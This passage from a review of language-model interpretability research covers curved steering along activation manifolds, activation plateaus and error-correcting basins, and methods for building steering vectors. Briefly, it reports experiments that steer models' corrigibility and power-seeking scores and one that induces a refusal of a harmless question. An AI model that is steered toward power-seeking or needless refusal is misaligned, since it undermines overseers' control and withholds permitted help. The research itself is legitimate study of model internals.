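The same idea extends to concepts with more than one coordinate. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a representation manifold as the image of a concept under a continuous map that sends different values to different points. A range of values becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet. Each shape may bend so that it spans more dimensions than its own.

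Wurgaft and colleagues tested a grid that Llama had to learn from its prompt. They assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with long random walks over it. The activations came to reflect the grid's layout. When they fitted a smooth sheet to the activations and steered along one of its two coordinates, the predicted position moved mostly vertically or mostly horizontally, depending on the coordinate. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on familiar sequences such as the calendar, although the grid is still an ordered concept with known coordinates.

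### Beliefs about numbers

Unlike the day of the week, an estimate can vary almost continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve. Varying both gave a surface, which adding the two curves together did not reproduce.

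The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700 with a difference of means. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the distribution was much wider than it should have been. Steering along a spline through the centroids kept the width close to 100.

This result is more surprising than it looks. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of the number x is, up to a constant,

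−(x − μ)² / 2σ²

Averaging this formula for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives the same parabola centred on 500, plus a constant that the softmax removes. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, a straight path at the last layer would therefore shift the mean without changing the width, apart from any effect of normalisation. The widening suggests that the model's logits are not parabolas. They probably flatten far from the mean, as in the weekday example, where the logits of distant days differ little.

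A wide distribution can also occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the list's mean from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Even if some text would produce similar uncertainty, straight steering is a problem for control because it changed a second property that the researchers wanted to keep fixed.

### Is there anything between the points?

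A spline may pass through regions with no data. Engels and colleagues found seven separate clusters on the weekday circle, but phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the gaps between clusters might represent the time of day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between neighbouring days on the weekday circle represent the time of day in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that they do not. Stating the hour in a prompt moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction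 that separates early from late hours, changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the activations also fell into seven clusters.

Steering around the circle at layer 2 changed the output in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the output changed more smoothly. A smooth change in late layers may therefore mean only that steering blends two answers shortly before the output, without passing through any intermediate concept.

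Circles can also arise from separate one-dimensional features, as Prieto and colleagues found in toy networks that arranged the months in an ordered circle. If how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, the main components of their correlation matrix are sine and cosine waves. Compressing the twelve features onto two such components places them on a circle. The weekday circle could likewise consist of seven one-dimensional features whose directions overlap more for days that are closer together in the week. This would be a special case of the sparse combinations of directions that SAEs assume. Engels and colleagues also regard their circles as linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace and adds to the rest of the activation.

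### Curveball steering

Most steering aims at traits with no natural order. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried curved paths for these traits as well. It uses kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of coordinates to each activation and runs PCA on the longer list. The method takes a straight step in this enlarged space and maps the result back to the residual stream, where the path is curved. It then restores the part of the activation that kernel PCA could not represent. Because the path bends, the same setting moves different activations in different directions and by different amounts.

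They compared it with a difference of means in two small models. For the first four concepts in the table, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the last four, the figures are increases in a score out of 100 that another model gave to free text.

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
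|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight free-text ones, with one tie. Linear steering barely moved Phi on any multiple-choice test, so it was a weak baseline there. The strength setting is a distance in a different space for each method, so it is hard to know whether the two methods steered equally strongly.

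Raval and colleagues support their case by comparing curved with straight distances, using autoencoders trained on the activations. They take a ratio of curved to straight distance above 1 as a sign of curvature. But the straight distance is between the autoencoder's compressed codes, which have their own scale, so a difference in scale could also produce a ratio other than 1.

### When a straight line is enough

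Much of the work on curved steering took place at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* accepts that linear steering succeeds when a concept lies on a straight line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Features that form circles are evidence against only the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version as almost certainly false, but finds ample evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

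Many steering targets are also binary. Researchers who want to make a model refuse or comply usually have two sets of prompts and therefore two centroids, and a spline through two points is a straight line. Fitting a curve requires other information, such as the variation within each set that Curveball uses. If the aim is only to reach the other centroid, the model's behavior at the points in between does not matter.

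A short straight step along the tangent of a curve stays close to the curve. On a circle of radius r, a tangent step of length s ends about s²/2r from the circle when s is small compared with r. A step of one tenth of the radius ends 0.5% of the radius away, but a step as long as the radius ends 41% of the radius away. How far a steering vector leaves the curve therefore depends on its length relative to the size of the curve, and a vector that is short compared with the activation may still be long compared with the weekday circle.

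Some measurements agree with the straight-line approximation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicted the effects of 14 steering directions from how far each one pushed along the difference of means. In all six cases tested, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher. For longer paths, a chain of short straight segments can approximate a spline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses this approach for temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, moving from each centroid to the next.

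Either way, one needs labelled examples along the curve and usually their order. Oozeer and colleagues avoid labelling individual prompts by learning distances from the model's outputs, but they still must supply the list of possible answers. Their method reached the intended answer more reliably than a line or a spline. It also kept the outputs much closer to natural ones for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. However, it replaced the whole activation while the other two changed only 64 dimensions, so the path is again not the only difference between the methods.

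There is little evidence beyond ordered concepts. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that for some pairs of personas the straight and curved paths nearly coincide, while for others the straight path crosses regions where no observed persona lies and the model becomes incoherent. This suggests that whether a curve is needed depends as much on the two endpoints as on the kind of concept. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only single-token answers and left refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. It is not obvious what the intermediate values of such behaviours would be, or whether one curve could represent them.

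## How the model treats points between and around natural activations

When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and rapidly between days. The output changes in similar steps between activations that don't share an ordered concept, and even when an activation moves in a random direction.

### Rotating an activation

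The basic experiment starts from a natural activation h at one layer and token position. Researchers choose a unit vector v at right angles to it and rotate h towards v by an angle α, keeping its norm constant:

h(α) = cos(α) h + sin(α) ‖h‖ v

They put the result back into the model, run the remaining layers and measure the change as either the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities or the distance between the old and new activations at a late layer. A rotation by α moves the activation by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, which is 17% at 10 degrees, 68% at 40 degrees and 141% at 90 degrees.

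An activation plateau is a neighbourhood of h in which the output of the later layers hardly changes, and a boundary is a place where it changes quickly. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, defines the plateau for a tolerance r as every point that a continuous path can reach from h while the output stays less than r from its value at h. Every continuous network has such a region around every point, even before training, so the interesting questions are how large the regions are and whether they are larger around natural activations than around other points.

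Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2 small's output changes little around natural activations. They rotated the activation after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token texts, towards random points with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The KL divergence from the output at the starting point barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random point instead, it rose immediately.

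These curves are flat partly because of the measure used. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for changes made just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to flatten it. When the effect is measured as distance at the last layer, the curve starts with a gentle slope instead of a flat stretch. Natural activations still tolerated larger changes than random points did by that measure.

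Forty degrees is also a large angle in this layer. Giglemiani and colleagues give a typical norm of 56 and a mean distance of about 40 between the natural activations of unrelated texts, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 42 degrees. GPT-2 therefore tolerates a random change about as large as the difference between two unrelated texts.

### Sharp boundaries between texts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last word. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed near its first value, jumped, and then stayed near its second. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

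Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the other two lie in the same one. Their curves show the change in output as a share of the total change along the path, so the curve for two similar prompts also ends at 100%, even if the output barely changed. The curves can therefore show where a boundary is, but not how much the output changes across it.

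Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the curves were almost straight. The regions are much larger than the pieces on which a network is roughly linear. A path that crossed a single boundary between regions typically switched the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates, the values that let signals through, in the last feedforward block alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Later work measured plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

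### Feedforward blocks create the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the jumps in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between two activations and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. This agrees with the weekday circle, where late interventions also gave smoother changes.

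Holding the attention outputs fixed at their average over the whole path barely altered the curves, but holding the feedforward outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. At the boundary, the feedforward blocks responded more strongly to small changes in their input, and more of their neurons switched on or off per unit of distance.

The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so normalisation is not necessary to produce them. However, this version was fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so its feedforward blocks may have learned to do some of what LayerNorm did.

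### Synthetic activations

If natural activations are just sums of a few features, it should be possible to build a convincing one from SAE latents. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small. Their simple method takes a natural activation and replaces each active latent with another that is active about equally often, at the same strength. Their structured method also reproduces the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

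They first moved natural activations towards the synthetic ones and noted where the model's output changed fastest. On average, this happened after a distance of 20.6 for natural targets, 21.7 for structured ones, 24.8 for simple ones and 26.2 for Gaussian random points. As a share of the path to the target, these distances were 52%, 56%, 57% and 65%, in the same order, so the structured recipe's advantage over the simple one came largely from its targets being closer.

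As starting points, the synthetic activations had narrower plateaus than natural activations. Plateaus around structured activations were about as wide as those around Gaussian points, and those around simple ones were narrower still. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. A point can therefore be a sparse combination of real latents, as the union-of-subspaces picture requires, without having as wide a plateau as a natural activation. The synthetic activations' plateaus may be narrower partly because the recipes ignored which latents tend to occur together. The study covered only one layer of one small model.

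### Feature-specific error correction

Superposition is a reason to expect plateaus. A network that computes with many overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them while still responding to the features themselves, so it should react more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several. An earlier experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel suggested this too, as rotations towards other natural activations changed the output sooner than random rotations did. Heimersheim later became less confident in that result because an improved baseline might explain much of the difference.

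Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a more specific test. For a pair of directions, they

1. rotated activations after layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards each direction alone and towards mixtures of the two;
2. measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts;
3. recorded the plateau-breaking angle, at which the change first reached a threshold, set at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction.

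Let x and y be the sizes of a mixture's two components when the plateau breaks, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau when that direction acts alone. The researchers fitted the curve

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

which is called a superellipse. If p = 2, the curve is a circle, so only the overall size of the change matters, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. As p increases, the curve bulges towards a square, and mixtures have to be larger. An equal mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction, which is 12% larger for p = 3 and 41% larger in the limit of a perfect square.

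An exponent of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition, because the response could not favour tens of thousands of feature directions over all their mixtures. The response would depend on vᵀAv, where v is the change and A is a d × d matrix. If A is equally sensitive to every direction, it does not distinguish features from mixtures. Otherwise, some mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a larger response than the least sensitive features do.

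| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Average differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

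The differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control, because they come from natural activations, as the concept directions do, but contain no common concept. The result for the concept directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, at other layers, and with other measures of change. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

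The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs to be about 5% larger than a pure one to break the plateau. If the same formula held for 100 features, an equal mixture would need to be about 35% larger.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the exponent to be higher for the model's true features, which difference-of-means vectors match only roughly. They checked this in a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from inputs with two active features out of as many as 16,384. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models.

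The toy network's activation function cubes small inputs, so it suppresses weak noise by design. The check shows that the method can detect this kind of error correction, but is weaker evidence about how language models behave. An exponent above 2 is also not enough to establish that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

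### Attracting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, continued the rotation through the full circle. They passed every point h(θ) on it through one or more layers, together written f, and computed two quantities:

norm growth = ‖f(h(θ))‖ / ‖h(θ)‖

speed = ‖d f(h(θ)) / dθ‖

A higher speed means that the layers spread nearby points farther apart. In many of the experiments, the researchers removed all context except the first token to isolate what the feedforward blocks do.

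Norms grew modestly around natural activations and much more in regions farther round the circle. Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance lay in a similar region of low growth, but their norms often shrank. Such shrinkage rarely happens by chance, because an addition 30% as long as the activation shortens it only if the cosine between the two is below −0.15, nearly ten standard deviations from zero for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

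Norm growth alone could therefore tell the two groups apart. The AUROC is the chance that a random natural activation ranks above a random synthetic one, so guessing gives 0.5. At each model's best layer, it was 0.965 for Qwen3-8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B, but it fell to 0.56 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.48 at layer 36 of Qwen. Still, synthetic points can match the mean and covariance of natural activations and be clearly off-distribution by their norm growth.

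As the Gaussian points passed through further layers, their norms began to grow at rates closer to those of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the points into more natural regions. Some of the change could happen without the model correcting the points, because the vectors added by later layers outgrow the original one.

Speed at a single layer did not distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones, but speeds at several layers together did. On a circle through two natural activations, speed was low near each activation and rose to a barrier between them. Pairs of Gaussian points usually had no such barrier. Barrier height separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions attracting basins. The basins correspond to plateaus and the barriers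 to boundaries.

"Attracting" is a stronger term than "plateau" because it implies that nearby points converge, which low speed relative to the surroundings does not establish. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how strongly the layers of Pythia models stretch small perturbations, after allowing for the growth of the norm. Training made individual layers more sensitive, but the directions that one layer expands became less aligned with those that the next layer expands. The model as a whole therefore stretched perturbations only moderately, but it did not shrink them all, as convergence would require.

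### Choosing the steering strength by basin

If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues computed average activations for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. In the directions of these vectors they found three basins, one for each language, with the English basin the largest. When they rotated an activation from English towards Chinese, the model's top token was English while the activation was in the English basin and Chinese once it was in the Chinese basin.

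They saw a similar pair of basins for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at only the first token of the response into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The activations at later tokens then tended to fall into the refusal basin without further steering. These observations come from a few illustrative responses.

The language experiment was larger. Finlayson and colleagues compared the adaptive method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 tokens of other English web text. For each token, the adaptive method searches along the steering direction for the deepest point of the neighbouring basin, where speed is lowest, and sets the strength to reach that point. They had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, so the other web text tests whether each method works outside the tuning distribution.

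| Steering strength | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled difference of means | 17.16% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 11.18% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive, by basin | 10.55% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 4.43% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

The figures count the model's most likely next token and leave out tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation. On other web text, the adaptive method reduced non-Chinese tokens from 8.18% to 6.61%, which is 37% of the possible improvement over the tuned strength. On Wikipedia, it achieved only 9% of the possible improvement.

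The test checks only the script of one token, not whether the Chinese is fluent or appropriate. It also compares a strength chosen for each token with a single strength for all tokens, so some of the gain could come from varying the strength rather than from using basins. A useful control would vary the strength without using basins, for example by moving every activation to the same position along the steering direction.

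### Error correction or a by-product?

We can expect plateaus even without superposition, because a model that predicts well has to make similar predictions for texts that differ in irrelevant ways. Its output therefore can't change much with the small differences between those texts' activations. Training never requires the same stability around points that no text produces. This explains why plateaus would be useful, but not how the layers create them.

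Normalisation can correct errors without any component detecting them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads and found that LayerNorm by itself restored part of the lost effect. Removing a head tends to shorten the activation, so normalisation scales up what remains. But normalisation doesn't fully explain plateaus, because they remain in a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, and normalisation alone would treat perpendicular changes of equal size alike, which corresponds to p = 2.

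Saturation in the feedforward blocks is a better candidate explanation. A neuron whose input is well below zero outputs almost nothing, and a small change to that input barely changes the output. In Heimersheim and Turner's test of GPT2-XL, natural activations switched on about a quarter as many neurons as random vectors did, so a perturbation of a given size probably affects fewer neurons when it is applied to a natural activation.

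Saturation and error correction are compatible explanations. A neuron that responds to strong inputs but not weak ones behaves as superposition requires, and such thresholds can produce exponents above 2. It remains unclear whether training produced these thresholds because they suppress interference between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider the possibility that the layers move activations back towards a low-dimensional manifold without treating fixed feature directions specially.

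In some models, layers also cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the additions of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in pretraining and emerged as pretraining continued.

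This cancellation depends on what the previous layer adds. When Patrawala and colleagues enlarged one layer's addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer also cancelled some components almost completely and amplified others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the inappropriate ones, though they did not test this directly.

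But plateaus do not require this mechanism, because the GPT-2 and Phi families both have plateaus and Patrawala and colleagues did not find the mechanism in either. Where it exists, it may make a model more robust, and a steering vector that resembles a layer's usual output may have to overcome it.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of computing faults, found that early and middle layers dampen injected errors, while the final layers have too few layers after them to do so. Any of these mechanisms could produce that pattern. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that feedforward saturation is the main mechanism in that model and that normalisation may contribute, but nobody has repeated the full set of controls in a recent large model.

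### Wide plateaus in a nearly empty space

Wide plateaus seem hard to reconcile with natural activations occupying so little of the space. If natural activations are sums of about 100 features, nearly every point in the space is far from any such sum. Yet a model can tolerate a random change that moves an activation by 68% of its length.

A plateau can extend 40 degrees and still occupy almost none of the space, partly because 40 degrees is a small angle in high dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, a round cap with a radius of 40 degrees covers less than 10⁻¹⁴⁷ of the sphere. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so even if each had its own cap, together they would cover less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere. These figures are only a rough guide, because real plateaus are not round and extend farther in directions chosen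 without regard to the covariance of natural activations.

A large move can also leave each feature's readout almost unchanged. In the earlier example, 100 of 65,536 features are active, the activation has a norm of 10, and a readout is 1 ± 0.16 for an active feature and 0 ± 0.16 for an inactive one. Rotating the activation by 40 degrees in a random direction multiplies the active readouts by cos 40°, to about 0.77. The noise stays at 0.16 because it depends on the total norm, which rotation doesn't change.

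With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would miss only about four of the 100 active features and have no more false alarms than before, even though 41% of the activation's squared length lies in the random direction. The point is far off-distribution when measured by its distance from the nearest sparse combination, but a block that reads it through thresholds would respond to it much as it would to the original. At 60 degrees, the active readouts fall to 0.5, and the model would miss about half of them.

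The same reasoning applies to a path between two natural activations that share no active features. When the path is 30% complete, the first activation's features have a strength of 0.7 and the second's have 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps the first set and removes the second. Giglemiani and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in GPT-2, where the fastest change usually came between 30% and 70% of the way.

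Small random changes may also have little effect because only changes in a few directions carry through to the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to estimate how a small change at the start affects the final activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, meaning that about seven of the 4,096 input directions dominate. A random change has on average less than 0.2% of its squared length in those directions.

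The low rank comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. Effective rank gives little weight to weak directions, so these may still have some influence. The calculation also describes only small changes around natural activations and cannot explain why random points are more sensitive.

These explanations apply to changes spread over many directions. In the worked example, a rotation of less than 6 degrees towards a single inactive feature is enough to raise that feature's readout to 1, while a random rotation of 40 degrees barely affects the readout. The exponents near 2.3 suggest that real models are much less selective than a sharp cut-off would make them. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim counted a plateau as broken only when the response reached half of its maximum, and switching on one feature may change the output by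 much less.

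## Which way a steering vector points

A steering vector's effect depends heavily on its direction, because a small turn towards a feature can change that feature's readout far more than a large random turn does. Researchers use several methods to find the direction, and these give different vectors even for the same prompts.

### From one pair of prompts to an average

The simplest way to make a steering vector needs two prompts, such as a polite request and a rude one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two standard versions. Activation Addition takes a single pair, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the average at every position during generation.

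A single difference contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, including accidents of wording. Suppose each pair's difference has a part of length 1 that all pairs share and a part of length 3 that is unique to that pair. One difference then has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared part. Averaging the differences from 100 pairs shrinks the unique part to 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96.

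In this example, the cosine between the differences of two pairs is 0.1. Steering tends to work better when this cosine is higher. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the training differences pointed in more similar directions.

Averaging doesn't remove a difference that is the same in every pair. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, built each pair from a multiple-choice question, appending "(A)" to one copy and "(B)" to the other. If A were always the desired answer, the vector would include the difference between the two letters. They assigned the letters at random, so with 340 pairs, about 5% of the letter difference typically remains in the average.

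Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, write the result in terms of features. If activations are sums of features with directions wₖ and strengths sₖ, the difference of means is

v = Σₖ (s̄ₖ⁺ − s̄ₖ⁻) wₖ

where s̄ₖ⁺ and s̄ₖ⁻ are the feature's average strengths in the two sets of prompts. Any constant offset cancels. Every feature whose average differs contributes, wanted or not. A feature with the same average in both sets contributes nothing, even if it varies far more in one of them.

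### Two correlated features, and what whitening changes

Let politeness and formality have perpendicular directions p and f, each of length 1. The polite prompts score 1 higher on politeness, and in all prompts each unit of politeness brings two units of formality, plus some independent variation. The difference of means is then

v = p + 2f

It lies 63 degrees from the politeness direction, and formality makes up 80% of its squared length.

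Whitening multiplies v by the inverse of W, the covariance of activations within each set. (The causal inner product uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors instead.) Say that politeness has a variance of 0.25 within each set, and the independent part of formality a variance of 1. Formality then has a total variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with politeness, and the calculation gives

W⁻¹v = 4p

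Formality has disappeared because it rises and falls with politeness in the same proportion within each set as between the sets. Once politeness is known, formality adds no evidence about which set a prompt belongs to.

Whitening works less well if the imbalance comes from the choice of prompts, for instance if the polite ones came from business letters. If formality varies independently of politeness within each set, again with a variance of 1, whitening gives 4p + 2f. That is still 27 degrees from politeness, though much closer than 63 degrees.

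Under standard assumptions, the whitened vector is the best linear readout for telling the two sets apart, but it is not always the best vector to add. If p and f have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, whitening in the first case gives a multiple of p − 0.5f. This vector's dot product with f is zero, so formality doesn't affect the readout, but adding the vector to an activation removes half a unit of formality for every unit of politeness it adds.

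With 128 prompts in each set, W has a rank of at most 254, so it has no inverse in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Pham and colleagues add the same constant to the variance in every direction before inverting W. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to the plain difference of means. Whitening also returns the difference of means if activations vary equally in all directions within each set.

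In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) added an unwanted feature to training data to measure how much harm it can do. For ten concepts, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The steering vector, computed as the concept's mean minus the average of all concepts' means, had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306.

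Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543, close to the 0.583 they reached by removing the topic direction. Unlike that removal, the method needs no topic labels, but it needs examples of other concepts for comparison.

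### Probes, principal components, SAE latents and optimisation

A linear probe is a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets by their activations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the probe's weights as a steering vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Like whitening, this favours directions in which each set varies little. It can also pick up any incidental difference in the training prompts that separates the sets. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, includes a method that estimates the signal a probe detects instead of using the probe's weights. The usual estimate multiplies the weights by the covariance. For a whitened difference of means, this gives WW⁻¹v = v, which undoes the whitening.

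The first principal component of the pairs' differences is the direction in which they vary most, which could reflect the topic of the prompt, for example. It does not estimate their average, because standard PCA first subtracts that average, which is the difference of means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if all the differences were equal, the ideal case for steering, the first component would not exist.

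One of the two versions in *EasySteer* (2025), a software library, avoids this by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both activations in the pair. The shared shift then appears with a positive sign in one activation and a negative sign in the other, so it counts as variance, and PCA can find it if it is larger than the other variation. PCA does not determine the sign of the vector, since v and −v describe the same axis, so the library chooses the sign that gives positive examples the higher average projection.

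Steering with an SAE latent requires no contrasting prompts. One picks a latent whose label matches the concept and adds its decoder vector wₖ, the direction the SAE uses to rebuild activations. But the label may be wrong, and feature splitting may have left the latent with only part of the concept.

Direct optimisation adjusts the vector until the model produces the desired output, without using activations from contrasting prompts. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) did this for one sentence at a time, searching for the vector that made a small GPT-2 most likely to produce that sentence. Later methods train one vector on many responses that show the desired behaviour. The vector can also encode other features those responses share, such as their length or opening words, and the training does not require it to resemble a direction found in natural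 activations.

### Finding a concept is easier than steering towards it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. The detection test measured how well a vector identified new texts that contain the concept. In the steering test, another model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

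| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Wins against labelled SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| First component of random pairs' differences | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
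| First component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Optimised vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but scores less than half as much on steering. This fits the distinction between a readout and a displacement. Similarly, in the two SAE rows, choosing the latent that best detects the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The last row is better evidence about one training recipe than about optimisation in general, because ReFT-r1 is optimised too.

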